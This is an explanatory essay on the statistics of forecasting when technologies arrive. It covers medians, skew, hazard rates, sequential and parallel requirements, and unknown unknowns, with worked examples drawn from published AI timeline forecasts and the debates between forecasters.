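# Balance and asymmetry in probabilistic forecasts of technological progress

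## What does a forecast of a technology's arrival date say?

Technological forecasting means estimating what new machines and methods will be able to do, and when. Much of it concerns arrival dates. An arrival date is when a technology first meets a defined milestone, such as a fusion plant selling electricity to a grid or a battery pack costing less than a stated price. Nobody can know such a date in advance, so forecasters who want to be exact give probabilities, such as a 10 per cent chance by one year and an even chance by a later one.

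Suppose a forecaster gives a technology an even chance of arriving by 2035. She then considers that obstacles she has not thought of may delay it, and that shortcuts she has not thought of may bring it sooner. Neither keeping the date at 2035 nor moving it later is right in general. Some people would keep it because they think the two doubts cancel, while others would add a few years because large projects are known for running late. People who argue about this often misunderstand each other because "2035" can mean several different things.

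A forecast arrival date depends partly on how the milestone is defined. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) re-examined a 2023 survey of AI researchers that used two wordings for much the same prospect. One question was when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was when it would be possible to build machines that do any occupation better and more cheaply. The survey's original analysis gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2110 for occupations, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Two forecasters who name different years may therefore expect the same progress but have different milestones in mind.

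### Dividing up the probability

The remaining problems are statistical. A probability distribution over arrival dates divides 100 per cent of the probability among the possible dates. The following invented example is for a technology that does not exist yet, with years counted from today.

| Period of arrival | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
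| Year 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Year 2 | 20% | 30% |
| Year 3 | 12% | 42% |
| Year 4 | 8% | 50% |
| Years 5–10 | 25% | 75% |
| Years 11–20 | 15% | 90% |
| Years 21–60 | 10% | 100% |

The *mode* is the single most likely date, here year 2. The technology still has an 80 per cent chance of arriving in some other year, and a 70 per cent chance of arriving after year 2.

The *median* is the date with half the probability on each side. If $T$ is the unknown arrival date, the median $m$ satisfies $P(T \le m) = 1/2$. In the table, it falls at the end of year 4.

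*Percentiles* extend the same idea to other fractions. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster sees a 10 per cent chance of arrival (the end of year 1), and the 90th is the date by which she sees a 90 per cent chance (the end of year 20). The period between them is the 80 per cent interval, which she gives an 80 per cent chance of containing the arrival date.

The *mean* is the sum of each possible date multiplied by its probability. If arrivals are spread evenly within each period, the mean here is about nine years, more than double the median. It also depends heavily on how far the last row extends. If that row ran from year 21 to year 220, the mean would rise to about 17 years, while the median would stay the same. A forecast that allows any chance that the technology never arrives has no finite mean. When answers are pooled from many people, a few extreme ones can also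 greatly raise the mean. When the 2023 survey asked for the number of years until an even chance of automating all occupations, the median answer was 70 years and the mean, by Adamczewski's count, was 784,000, because a few respondents had typed in enormous numbers.

*Skew* means lopsidedness. In the table, the earlier half of the probability falls within four years, and the later half spreads over the next 56.

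The *hazard rate* is the chance that the technology arrives in the next period, given that it has not arrived yet:

$$h_t = \frac{P(T = t)}{P(T \ge t)}$$

In year 2 the hazard is 20 out of the remaining 90, or 22 per cent. By year 4 it falls to 8 out of 58, or 14 per cent. This decline would suit a forecaster who suspects that the problem is hard if the obvious route has not worked within a couple of years.

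*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives forecasts for the arrival of a hundred technologies, about ten arrive before her 10th percentiles and about fifty before her medians. A single arrival is little evidence of whether a forecaster is calibrated. The table gives a 25 per cent chance of a wait longer than ten years, so an arrival in year 15 would not count much against it.

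### Why the late side is longer

Forecasts of a technology's arrival date usually have a long tail of late dates, mainly because a technology that has not arrived by today cannot arrive earlier, but there is no last date by which it must arrive. If a forecaster's median is ten years away, the technology can arrive at most ten years before the median, but it could arrive fifty years after it, or never.

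A forecast can lean heavily to the late side like this even if the forecaster is not pessimistic and assumes nothing about setbacks. If a technology has a constant 10 per cent hazard, meaning a one in ten chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already, the chance that it is still missing after $t$ years is $0.9^t$. The first year is the most likely year of arrival, since the technology can arrive in a later year only if it failed to arrive in every year before. The median falls in year 7, the mean is year 10, and the 90th percentile falls in year 22.

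Almost all published forecasts of artificial intelligence have this shape. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought, Ord (2026) compared three forecasts from 2023 of when AI could replace 99 per cent of fully remote jobs. The forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, disagreed a good deal about the median, but their curves looked like one curve stretched by different amounts and overlapped over much of their range. Ord also reproduced a collection of leading estimates that the research group Epoch AI had assembled in 2023, all with 80 per cent intervals at least fifty years wide.

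### Three descriptions of one forecast

Kokotajlo is a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes dated predictions and scenarios about AI, and he has a reputation for expecting advanced AI soon. Ord discusses Kokotajlo's probability distribution from early 2026 for when an AI system will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution is Kokotajlo's final judgement after adjusting the output of a formal model. It peaks in 2028, but he saw only a 27 per cent chance that the system would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

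Three journalists could describe the same curve of Kokotajlo's and give their readers very different impressions. One could report that he expects such a system in 2028, and defend this as his most likely year. Another could say 2030, the year by which he thought the chances were about even. A third could say that it will probably come in the next 25 years, which is roughly the 80 per cent interval.

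Ord doubts that any single number can summarize the forecast. He points out that the median falls at a fairly undistinguished spot on the graph, and that most people who hear "4 years" will take it to mean something between three and five. He imagines a policy maker concluding that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, and thinks this summary is unfair but still better than "4 years". It does leave out quite a lot. The median's undistinguished appearance is also not a flaw, because readers notice the height of a curve, while the median depends on the area to each side.

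Ord divides the distribution into US presidential terms, which shows some of the information that "no idea" leaves out. The distribution gives a 28 per cent chance that the system arrives during the current term, which ends in January 2029. The chance is 35 per cent for the next term, 13 per cent for the one after that, and 24 per cent for all later terms together. That makes a 63 per cent chance of arrival by January 2033.

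The same figures yield hazard rates. If the current term ends without an arrival, 72 per cent of the original probability is left, so the chance for the following term is 35 out of 72, or 49 per cent. If that term also passes without an arrival, the chance for the next is 13 out of 37, or 35 per cent. The current term had under three years left when the essay appeared in March 2026, so yearly rates are fairer to compare. They are roughly 11 per cent up to January 2029, 15 per cent in the following term and 10 per cent in the one after that. The hazard is highest after the most likely year because the chance of an arrival in any given year falls only a little after 2028, while the probability that the technology has not yet arrived falls faster.

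Even people who should know better confuse the mode with the median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) set its scenario of superhuman AI in what was then the group's modal year, while their medians were somewhat later. Several newspapers then compared that old mode with newer median-based figures and reported that the group had put off its prediction. The AI Futures Project's January 2026 correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, shows that Kokotajlo's median did move, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030. Starting from the 2027 mode instead overstates the delay by about a year.

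Kokotajlo's dates have moved again since Ord's essay, so the curve there shows only what he forecast at the time. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published two weeks after the essay, brought the median for the same milestone forward by about a year and a half. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo's earlier distribution had given 28 per cent for the whole period up to January 2029. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the November range assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, and the group admits that its forecasts from early in the year were unclear about this. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that forecasters are updating too quickly, because their evidence concerns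 the automation of AI research and does not bear on the further step to expert-level ability in everything else.

### What a balanced forecast has to balance

People call a forecast balanced in at least three senses, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

An estimate is balanced, in the sense that applies to a median, if it is as likely to be too early as too late. This condition does not limit how early or late the technology might arrive.

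A second sense is symmetry, meaning that the distribution has the same shape on both sides of its middle, so a miss of five years too early is as likely as one of five years too late. Distributions of arrival dates are rarely symmetric, and a median does not require symmetry. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published their percentiles for a milestone they call the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. The forecasts are from August 2026 and assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

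| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 10th percentile to median | Median to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Jan 2027 | Nov 2027 | Apr 2030 | 10 months | 2 years 5 months |
| Halstead | Jan 2027 | Jan 2029 | Jan 2050 | 2 years | 21 years |
| Lifland | Jun 2027 | Jan 2030 | Oct 2070 | 2 years 7 months | 40 years 9 months |

Each of the last two columns holds 40 per cent of the forecaster's probability. Lifland thinks the milestone is as likely to come in the 31 months before January 2030 as in the four decades after it. His distribution is very lopsided, but half the probability still lies on each side of his median, because a median doesn't depend on how far away the probability lies. If he moved his 90th percentile from 2070 to 2170 and changed nothing before 2030, the median would stay the same.

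The third sense of balance, familiar from newspapers and committees, is an equal number of arguments for each side. A median does not require this either. In the same update, Lifland gives two main reasons for departing from the formal model's date for the Automated Coder: the model may contain undiscovered mistakes, and a shortage of training data may slow progress. Both push his date later. He lists nothing of similar weight that would pull it earlier, but this is no sign of bias, since the model's output already includes the measured trends that make an early date plausible. One could fairly dispute how much time he added, but counting his reasons will not settle it, because one strong argument can outweigh five weak ones, and several arguments may be the same argument in different words.

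So only the first of the three is a requirement, and it is harder to meet than it sounds. A forecaster who names a median date believes the technology is as likely to arrive before it as after it. But that date may no longer be her median once she accounts for what she left out.

The median arrival date for the invented technology described earlier was the end of year 4. If the forecaster learns of an obstacle that would affect only the slow routes, turning waits of fifteen years into waits of forty, the tail grows longer but the median does not move. If the obstacle would instead delay every arrival she had expected in year 4, moving that 8 per cent of probability into years 5 to 10, only 42 per cent is left in the first four years, and the median moves to about the middle of year 6. A shortcut that brought 8 per cent forward from years 5–10 into year 4 would exactly undo this change. Adjusting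 for obstacles and shortcuts that she can name is simple arithmetic. The main question is whether the ones she cannot name tend to move more probability across the median in one direction than in the other, and how anyone could tell.

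## When does uncertainty in both directions leave the median unchanged?

Suppose a forecaster has a median date $m$. She then thinks again about what might go wrong and what might go better than planned. In some of the futures where the technology was going to arrive after $m$, it now arrives before $m$. Call their total probability $a$. Other futures cross the opposite way, with total probability $b$. All the rest stay on the side where they were, even if their dates change. The probability of arrival by the old median is now

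$$P(T \le m) = 0.5 + a - b$$

so $m$ remains the median only if $a = b$. The median moves earlier if $a$ is larger and later if $b$ is larger.

When equal amounts of probability cross the median in each direction, the median stays the same however far they move, but the mean can change. Suppose the median is 2035, an obstacle delays 5 per cent of the probability from 2034 to 2036, and a shortcut brings another 5 per cent forward from 2060 to 2030. The median stays at 2035, but the mean falls by 1.4 years, because the obstacle adds 0.05 × 2 years and the shortcut subtracts 0.05 × 30. A forecaster who believes that bad surprises are much bigger than good ones therefore has reason to change her median only if she also believes that bad surprises are more likely to move the arrival across that date.

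If $a$ and $b$ differ, the size of the shift depends on how much probability lies near the old median, so the same doubt moves the median of a vague forecast further than that of a sharp one. With $a$ at 5 per cent and $b$ at 15 per cent, only 40 per cent is left before the old median, and the new median is the date by which another 10 per cent has accumulated. That is one year later if the years just after the old median hold 10 per cent each, but five years later if they hold 2 per cent each.

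People usually think about uncertainty in terms of how fast the work will go, how many steps remain or how likely a breakthrough is in any year, rather than how much probability moves across a date. Uncertainty that is symmetric in one of the first three quantities can become asymmetric when the forecaster converts it into dates. The examples below use invented numbers to show when this happens.

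### Uncertain speed

A forecaster expects 1 unit of progress a year toward a technology that is 10 units away, so she predicts it will arrive in 10 years. She then acknowledges that 0.5 and 2 units a year are just as likely as 1. This gives three equally likely waits of 20, 10 and 5 years. The median is still 10 years, but the mean rises to 11.7, because halving the speed adds ten years to the wait and doubling it removes only five.

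In *Why software projects take longer than you think*, the software engineer Erik Bernhardsson (2019) applies the same arithmetic to a task that may take half a week, one week or two weeks. He also compared actual and estimated times for a set of real software projects. The median ratio of actual to estimated time was exactly 1, and the mean was 1.81. The developers' estimates were therefore balanced in the median sense, even though projects took far longer than estimated on average. Bernhardsson found the data online and doubts that they represent software development in general.

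The median is unchanged here because only one quantity is uncertain and a higher speed always means an earlier date, so the middle speed gives the middle date. The spacing of the speeds does not matter. With speeds of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the waits are 20, 10 and 6.7 years, and the median is again 10.

Means do not carry over as medians do. Savage, in *The Flaw of Averages Trifecta*, gives the general principle, known as Jensen's inequality, that the average of a nonlinear function is generally not the function of the average input. The three speeds of 0.5, 1 and 2 average 1.17 units a year, and a forecaster who divides 10 by that gets 8.6 years, which is earlier than both the median wait and the mean wait even though she made no optimistic assumptions.

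Uncertainty in forecasts of technology costs is often symmetric in ratios, so that a cost twice the forecast is as likely as a cost half of it. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) models the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk around a steady trend. The forecast can miss because the trend is estimated from past data and because random shocks accumulate. The paper forecasts the median cost for a given year, which neither source of error changes. However, uncertainty about the trend makes the mean cost grow without limit as the forecast extends further ahead.

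The median also stays the same when a forecaster multiplies or divides independent quantities that are uncertain by the same factor in both directions, but it can shift when she adds them. Suppose the distance is equally likely to be 5, 10 or 20 units, and the speed 0.5, 1 or 2 units a year. The nine equally likely waits run from 2.5 to 40 years, and their median is 10 years, the same as the wait calculated from the middle distance and speed.

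### Stages that follow one another

Suppose the technology needs two stages of work, each with a median of five years, and the second cannot start until the first is finished. The median for the total time is not necessarily ten years.

Let each stage have a constant hazard rate $\lambda$, acting continuously rather than once a year. The chance that a stage is still unfinished after $t$ years is then $e^{-\lambda t}$, which statisticians call an exponential distribution, and a five-year median means that $\lambda = \ln 2 / 5$, or about 0.139. If the two stages are independent, the chance that both are finished by year $t$ is

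$$P(T \le t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t} - \lambda t\, e^{-\lambda t}$$

where the subtracted terms are the chances that neither stage is finished and that only the first is. At year 10 this comes to 40 per cent. It reaches a half at 12.1 years.

The missing two years come from the skew in each stage's duration, which has a mean of 7.2 years. When one stage runs long, finishing the other quickly often cannot make up the lost time. The error from adding medians grows when the work is divided into more stages. Ten stages with one-year medians have a joint median of 13.9 years, which is much closer to the sum of their means, 14.4, than to the sum of their medians, 10.

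Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, in *When 2 + 2 should be 5*, call this the summation fallacy. People can safely add only means, also called expected values. In an example from Jørgensen's slides, *The world is skewed*, a shopping trip has a most likely cost of 50, a median of 60 and a mean of 65, so a hundred trips will most likely cost about 6,500. Adding the medians gives 6,000, and adding the most likely costs gives 5,000.

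In the same slides, Jørgensen reports asking software professionals what they had meant by the estimates they had just given. Only 5 per cent chose the median, while 27 per cent chose the most likely effort and 37 per cent chose the effort needed if few or no problems came up. When the distribution of effort is skewed to the right, both of those usually lie below the median. Adding them up therefore underestimates the total, since even the sum of the medians tends to fall below the median of the total.

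The effect also appears in records of real work. An analysis of tens of thousands of interactions between clients and designers, published by Priceonomics, predicted each project's length by adding the median times of its steps. About 67 per cent of projects finished later than predicted. This is not surprising, since the two exponential stages above would take longer than the ten years obtained by adding their medians 60 per cent of the time.

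A sequence of stages does not always delay the median. If each stage were as likely to run over by any given amount as to run under by the same amount, the joint median would be exactly ten years. It would also be ten if the same hidden difficulty governed both stages so that they always took equally long, because the total would then be twice the length of one stage and the median would double too. Bernhardsson, who assumed independent tasks, suspected that correlation would complicate the analysis but lead to similar conclusions. That is true of the mean, which adds up whether or not the tasks are related, but not of the median, because a strong enough correlation removes the delay.

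### Requirements that run side by side

Some requirements can be met in parallel. A new kind of power station might need both a working reactor and a supply of fuel, with a separate team working on each. Suppose the time to meet each requirement has a symmetric, bell-shaped (normal) distribution with a median of 10 years and a standard deviation of 3 years.

If the technology depends on both requirements, it arrives when the slower one is met. Each has an even chance of being met by year 10, so the chance that both are met by then is a half times a half, or 25 per cent. In terms of the rule, a quarter of the probability has moved from before the median to after it, and none has moved the other way. The new median is the date by which each requirement has a $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 71 per cent, chance of being met. On a normal distribution, this is 0.545 standard deviations above the mean, at 11.6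 years.

If either requirement suffices, both are still missing at year 10 in only a quarter of cases, so the technology has a 75 per cent chance of having arrived by then, and the median falls to 8.4 years. The doubts about the two requirements are symmetric and identical in both cases, so the medians differ only because the technology needs one requirement in this case and both in the other.

The chances of 25 and 75 per cent hold for independent requirements with any shape of distribution, but the medians depend on the spread. With a standard deviation of one year instead of three, the medians would be 10.5 and 9.5 years.

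Project managers call this delay merge bias. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, a guide from the US government's audit office, gives the example of two tests that each have a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time. Both finish on time in only 36 per cent of cases, and adding a third such test lowers this to 22 per cent. The guide also describes a Coast Guard ship programme whose schedule had 57 activities leading into the delivery milestone, but whose review listed a single risk. Even if each activity had a 99 per cent chance of being ready, and the chances were independent, all 57 would be ready only 56 per cent of the time.

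The delay is greatest when the requirements have similar dates and those dates are very uncertain. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes such a case, in which the manager used PERT, a common scheduling method based on the path expected to take longest. The manager thought the chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor. A requirement that will almost certainly be ready early adds little delay. If one requirement has a median of 10 years and the other a median of 4, with the same standard deviation of 3, the chance that both are ready by year 10 is 49 per cent.

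The shift grows with the number of requirements. *The Seven Thirteen Deadly Sins of Averaging*, a list on the website of Savage's book, includes a software project with ten parallel tasks that average six months each. If each task has an even chance of finishing within six months, the chance that all ten do is less than one in a thousand. For ten requirements like those of the power station, the joint median would be 14.5 years.

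Correlation also weakens this effect. If the dates of the reactor and the fuel supply have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both depend on the same funding, the chance that both are ready by year 10 rises from a quarter to a third. With perfect correlation, the chance returns to a half.

A forecaster can also make this correction twice. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He deliberately left out evidence about how far the research had come, so only the direction of change in his results matters here. His basic model treated AGI as a single goal. When he split it into independent requirements, the chance of AGI by 2036, given none by the end of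 2020, rose under his central assumptions from 4.2 per cent with one requirement to 5.4 with two and 6.9 with a hundred.

This happened because Davidson held fixed the chance of success within the first hundred years of effort. He had based that chance partly on the record of other ambitious technologies, which had plausibly also needed several things to go right. With the total fixed, extra requirements could only move probability from the early decades to later ones. Similarly, a forecaster who says "ten years" because comparable technologies took ten years from start to finish has already included the delays from merging. She needs to add them only if she built her date from separate estimates for each part.

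Davidson also tried a version in which the steps had to happen in sequence, and it gave similar but stronger effects. He left the case in which any one of several achievements is enough for future work. Scheduling guides rarely cover that case either, because a project usually follows one plan. A technology, however, can have alternative routes. With three independent routes like the two above, any of which would be enough, the median falls to 7.5 years. Whether real technologies have more indispensable parts than alternative routes is an empirical question.

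### An uncertain chance of success each year

A forecaster who can't break the work into steps may still be able to estimate the chance of success in any given year. If the constant 10 per cent hazard used earlier applies continuously, the median is $\ln 2 / 0.1$, or 6.9 years.

She now decides that the true rate is equally likely to be 5 or 15 per cent. The average is still 10, but the median isn't still 6.9. It is the $t$ that solves

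$$\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-0.05t} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-0.15t} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

which is 7.6 years. By the old median of 6.9 years, the fast rate gives a 65 per cent chance of arrival and the slow rate 29 per cent. These average 47 per cent, so more probability has left the early side than has joined it. Raising a hazard has diminishing returns, since a technology can only arrive once.

Suppose instead that the rate is equally likely to be 5 or 20 per cent, half or double her original figure. The fast rate now gives a 75 per cent chance by year 6.9, and the average chance across the two rates is 52 per cent, so the median moves earlier, to 6.4 years. The same uncertainty raises the mean wait from 10 years to 12.5, because the slow rate has a mean of 20 years.

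Allowing for an error of five percentage points either way delays the median, while allowing for a factor of two either way advances it, though both sound balanced. The rate that offsets 5 per cent is about 17.7 per cent, which nobody would arrive at by thinking about symmetry. A forecaster has to decide which rates she considers equally likely and then calculate the median.

Davidson's basic model shows how much uncertainty about the chance of success can delay the median, even when the average chance stays the same. It treats each year of research as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. In his central version, the chance of success in the first year is 1 in 300. If that were known to be the true chance in every year, the median wait would be about 208 years. But he spreads his belief over many possible chances that average 1 in 300, and the probability of success within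 $n$ years becomes $n/(n+299)$. This reaches one half after 299 years, about 90 years later than if the chance were known.

This is because each year without an arrival is evidence for the slower rates. In the example with 5 and 15 per cent, ten such years would raise the probability of the slow rate from 50 to 73 per cent. The forecaster's hazard for the coming year would drop from 10 to 7.7 per cent, although neither rate had changed. Davidson made the same kind of update between models. He started with equal weight on a model with a first-year chance of 1 in 10 and one with a chance of 1 in 100, and the absence of AGI from 1956 to 2020 shifted the weights to 17 and 83 per cent.

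### Progress that fluctuates

In the example with uncertain speed, the speed was unknown but fixed. Progress can also vary from year to year around a rate that the forecaster knows. In this example, the distance is again 10 units and the average speed (the *drift*) is 1 unit a year, but progress also has symmetric, independent random fluctuations with a standard deviation of 2 units over a year. The technology arrives when progress first reaches 10 units.

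The time that such a random walk takes to reach a given level has an inverse Gaussian distribution. *Identification for Inverse Gaussian Channels* (2026), a paper in information theory, works through the algebra. For distance $d$, drift $v$ and volatility $\sigma$, the mean is $d/v$, and a second parameter, $d^2/\sigma^2$, sets the shape. Here the mean is 10 years, just as if there were no fluctuations at all. The chance of arrival by time $t$, in a formula given by Giner and Smyth (2016), in *statmod*, and rewritten here in terms of distance and drift, is

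$$P(T \le t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{vt-d}{\sigma\sqrt{t}}\right) + e^{2vd/\sigma^2}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{vt+d}{\sigma\sqrt{t}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. It reaches a half at about 8.4 years. The most likely date, from another of Giner and Smyth's formulas, is earlier still, at 5.7 years.

Symmetric fluctuations speed up arrival because only the first crossing of the 10-unit line counts. At year 10, progress is as likely to be above the line as below it, so the first term of the formula is exactly 0.5. The second term, 0.116, is the probability that a walk crossed the line earlier but is below it at year 10. The chance of arrival by year 10 is therefore 62 per cent.

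If a battery's price fluctuates and its median price in ten years is exactly $50, the median date for first reaching $50 is less than ten years away, because the price may dip below $50 and come back up before then. A forecaster who correctly predicts the median price might therefore give too late a date for reaching $50 by assuming that the two medians match.

The example exaggerates the effect for many other milestones. It has progress going backwards in 31 per cent of years, which is plausible for a price but hardly for engineering knowledge. If the volatility is 0.5 instead of 2, progress goes backwards in about one year in 44 and the median is 9.9 years. If progress can never be lost, the effect disappears. The technology has then arrived by year 10 only if progress is at least 10 units in that year, and if the chance of that is 50 per cent, the median is ten years.

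At the other extreme, progress might have no average direction. *Identification for Inverse Gaussian Channels* notes that the mean wait is then infinite. The median is still finite, at about 55 years for a distance of 10 and a volatility of 2.

### Which structures move the median

Real technologies usually combine several of these structures, and the effects can reverse. Suppose a technology has two independent routes, each made up of two exponential stages with five-year medians. One route has a median of 12.1 years. If either route is enough, the median is 7.8 years, and if the technology needs both, it is 17.8 years.

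For anything much more complicated, forecasters use a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, works out the arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. The median of those dates accounts for all the structures at once, if the forecaster described them correctly. GAO recommends the method for project schedules. Published dates don't always come from this median, and the AI Futures Project notes that one way of reporting a model's date can differ significantly from the median of its simulations.

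The table gives the results in years. The "simple estimate" is the date a forecaster would give if she ignored the uncertainty or just added the medians.

| Structure | Simple estimate | Median | Mean | Effect on the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One uncertain speed: 0.5, 1 or 2 units a year over 10 units | 10 | 10 | 11.7 | None |
| Two independent exponential stages in sequence, medians of 5 years | 10 | 12.1 | 14.4 | Later |
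| Two independent requirements in parallel, both needed | 10 | 11.6 | 11.7 | Later |
| Two independent requirements in parallel, either sufficient | 10 | 8.4 | 8.3 | Earlier |
| Hazard of 5% or 15% a year instead of 10% | 6.9 | 7.6 | 13.3 | Later |
| Hazard of 5% or 20% a year instead of 10% | 6.9 | 6.4 | 12.5 | Earlier |
| Fluctuating progress that can go backwards, volatility 2 | 10 | 8.4 | 10 | Earlier |

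## Do unforeseen obstacles and unforeseen shortcuts cancel out?

A forecaster can include in a simulation only the influences she has thought of. Forecasters call the rest *unknown unknowns* and disagree about which way they shift a forecast date. Some argue that she cannot know whether an influence she hasn't thought of will speed up or slow down progress, so she should leave her median date unchanged. Others reply that surprises usually cause delays. The median moves only if more probability crosses it in one direction than in the other, so the dispute is about whether unknown unknowns shift the date in a predictable direction.

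### The case for widening both sides

Kokotajlo argues that unknown unknowns should add probability to dates both earlier and later than the forecaster first expected, because there may be unknown accelerants as well as unknown blockers. He thinks many people add it only to later dates, which he calls "a huge mistake". If the best guess is $X$ years, extra doubt should make both $2X$ and $X/2$ more believable. As with the uncertain speeds in the previous section, giving these two equal weight raises the mean and leaves the median at $X$.

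A reader who had worked on civil engineering projects and consumer products objected that most surprises in those fields were obstacles, whereas surprises in computer chips and solar panels seemed balanced or even favourable. Kokotajlo replied that the construction and product examples show the *planning fallacy*, people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take when they imagine its steps. In his view, this is a flaw in how people forecast, not evidence about whether the world holds more obstacles than shortcuts.

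Whether a surprise counts as an obstacle or a shortcut depends on what the forecast already allowed for. A bridge that takes six years to build is late if the plan allowed four years and early if it allowed eight. If a plan lists the necessary steps and assumes that each goes well, nearly every surprise will be an obstacle. By contrast, a measured rate of progress in computer chips already includes the effects of decades of setbacks and lucky breaks. Nobody can tell whether surprises are more likely to delay or speed up progress relative to a forecast without knowing how the forecaster made the initial estimate.

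### Can bad shocks outweigh good ones?

In a 2025 review of *AI 2027*, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for a later median. *AI 2027* was built by repeatedly asking what the most plausible next step would be. Harms warned that this method can produce unrealistic schedules, as anyone who has used it to renovate a building knows. He expected real events to include some shocks, such as tariffs on AI chips, a war or strict new laws. A hardware breakthrough might speed up progress, but he argued that no good surprise could speed it up by as much as the worst surprises could delay it. He put the most likely story at the end of 2027 and the median at about 2030 or 2031.

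Part of that gap is the usual difference between a mode and a median, and would exist even if good and bad shocks were equally large. Harms's claim about the size of shocks needs a separate test, because a huge delay can greatly raise the mean while barely changing the median.

Suppose a technology is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, so that the median and mean are both 10 years. Now suppose a disaster delays its arrival by 20 years in a random tenth of possible futures, and a breakthrough brings it forward by two years in another random tenth. The disaster moves 5 per cent of the probability past year 10, because the technology would otherwise have arrived by then in half the futures affected. The breakthrough moves only 1 per cent to before the end of year 10, from futures in which the technology would have arrived in year 11 or 12. Together, they raise the median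 to 10.9 years and the mean to 11.8.

If the disaster lasts 200 years instead of 20, the mean rises to almost 30 years, but the median remains 10.9. If the breakthrough halves the wait instead of shortening it by two years, it brings every late case it affects back under 10 years, and the median returns to exactly 10.

Once a shock is large enough to move an arrival date across the median, a larger shock therefore has no further effect on the median. Civilizational collapse, one of Harms's examples, affects it no more than a 20-year delay would. His argument supports a later median if good surprises are usually too small to move late arrivals to before the median, or if they are rarer than bad ones. He does not try to show either, and a forecaster who thinks one discovery could halve the remaining work has reason to doubt the first.

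Some shocks are also excluded by a forecast's assumptions. Strict regulation would delay AI's actual arrival, but it is no reason to change a median based on the assumption of the fastest technically feasible development, as the AI Futures Project's recent medians are.

### "Four years or more?"

For *AI Timelines* (2023), Oliver Habryka brought together Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI), Ajeya Cotra (Open Philanthropy) and Ege Erdil (Epoch) for a three-hour written dialogue. Their median forecasts for when AI could do 99 per cent of fully remote jobs were 4, 13 and 40 years away, respectively.

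Cotra listed several weaknesses of the AI systems of the time, including difficulty learning new skills from a few examples and erratic behaviour when given strange inputs. She agreed with Kokotajlo that researchers could find ways round each problem, but she was unsure how long it would take. She argued that when the question is whether something will take four years or more than four years, doubt on any such point favours the longer time, and there is "little room for it to push in the other direction".

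Another participant asked why this would be true of four years and not twenty. Cotra answered that it would not be crazy to believe it of twenty years too, but that she knew of many more big, difficult changes across society that had taken twenty years than had taken four.

Her answer is stronger than the remark about room, because the period before the median date is short but still holds half the probability. Whether her doubt should move the forecast earlier or later depends on the date she would fall back on if her reasoning turned out to be wrong.

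Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that she has missed something important. If she has, her best guide is the general history of large technological changes, which suggests a 10 per cent chance of such a change within four years and a 50 per cent chance within twenty. If her own reasoning gives 50 per cent within four years, accounting for what she may have missed lowers her overall probability to 40 per cent. If her reasoning gives 50 per cent within twenty years, her probability stays the same, and if it gives 30 per cent within twenty years, her probability rises to 35 per cent.

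Erdil's forecast depended even more on such a fallback. He gave a 50 per cent chance that a model based on growing computing power captured most of what mattered. If he were sure of that model, he said, he would more or less agree with Cotra's 13 years. If it was wrong, he saw no other clear path to the technology and expected the much longer waits usual for things people believe possible but have no concrete plan to build. If a forecast like Cotra's implies, say, an 85 per cent chance within 40 years, the chance he assigns if the model is wrong must be only about 15 per cent for his median to be 40 years.

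Erdil also pointed out that nobody can make a distribution "more uncertain" without choosing a typical timescale for it. This is a problem for both Kokotajlo's rule and Cotra's, since widening a forecast evenly around $X$ assumes that $X$ is still the right centre when the reasoning behind it fails. But the choice of a fallback timescale can be fairly arbitrary. When another participant asked why the remaining engineering should take thirty years after 2030, rather than three or three hundred, Erdil said he was essentially stating betting odds based on intuition. Cotra thought he underrated the computing-power model, because it covers many routes to advanced AI and only one has to work.

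Over the following year, progress was faster than expected in some areas and slower in others. Cotra had expected AI agents to master a new set of tests, with tasks that take experts up to a few hours, within two or three years. By early 2025 she thought it would take half as long. But she had also expected a personal assistant good enough to book her flights, and it had not appeared. Overall, her forecast moved substantially earlier, and Erdil's median fell from 40 years to 30. One year of surprises cannot show whether unforeseen obstacles or unforeseen shortcuts matter more, but not all of these uncertainties led to delays.

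### Adding three years or doubling

Erdil mainly objected that Kokotajlo's forecast left little room for *Hofstadter's law*, the saying that things always take longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. A forecaster who takes the law literally can't set a date, because however much time she adds, it is still too little, so no date could be her median. To use the law, she has to decide which forecasts to correct and by how much.

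Kokotajlo thought of the correction as something like "add three years". Erdil preferred to multiply the remaining time, and said adding a fixed number of years seemed a poor method unless something specific to the field supported it.

The two methods hardly differ for short forecasts, but they differ much more for long ones. Adding three years to a two-year forecast gives five years, and doubling it gives four. For a twenty-year forecast, the results are 23 and 40 years.

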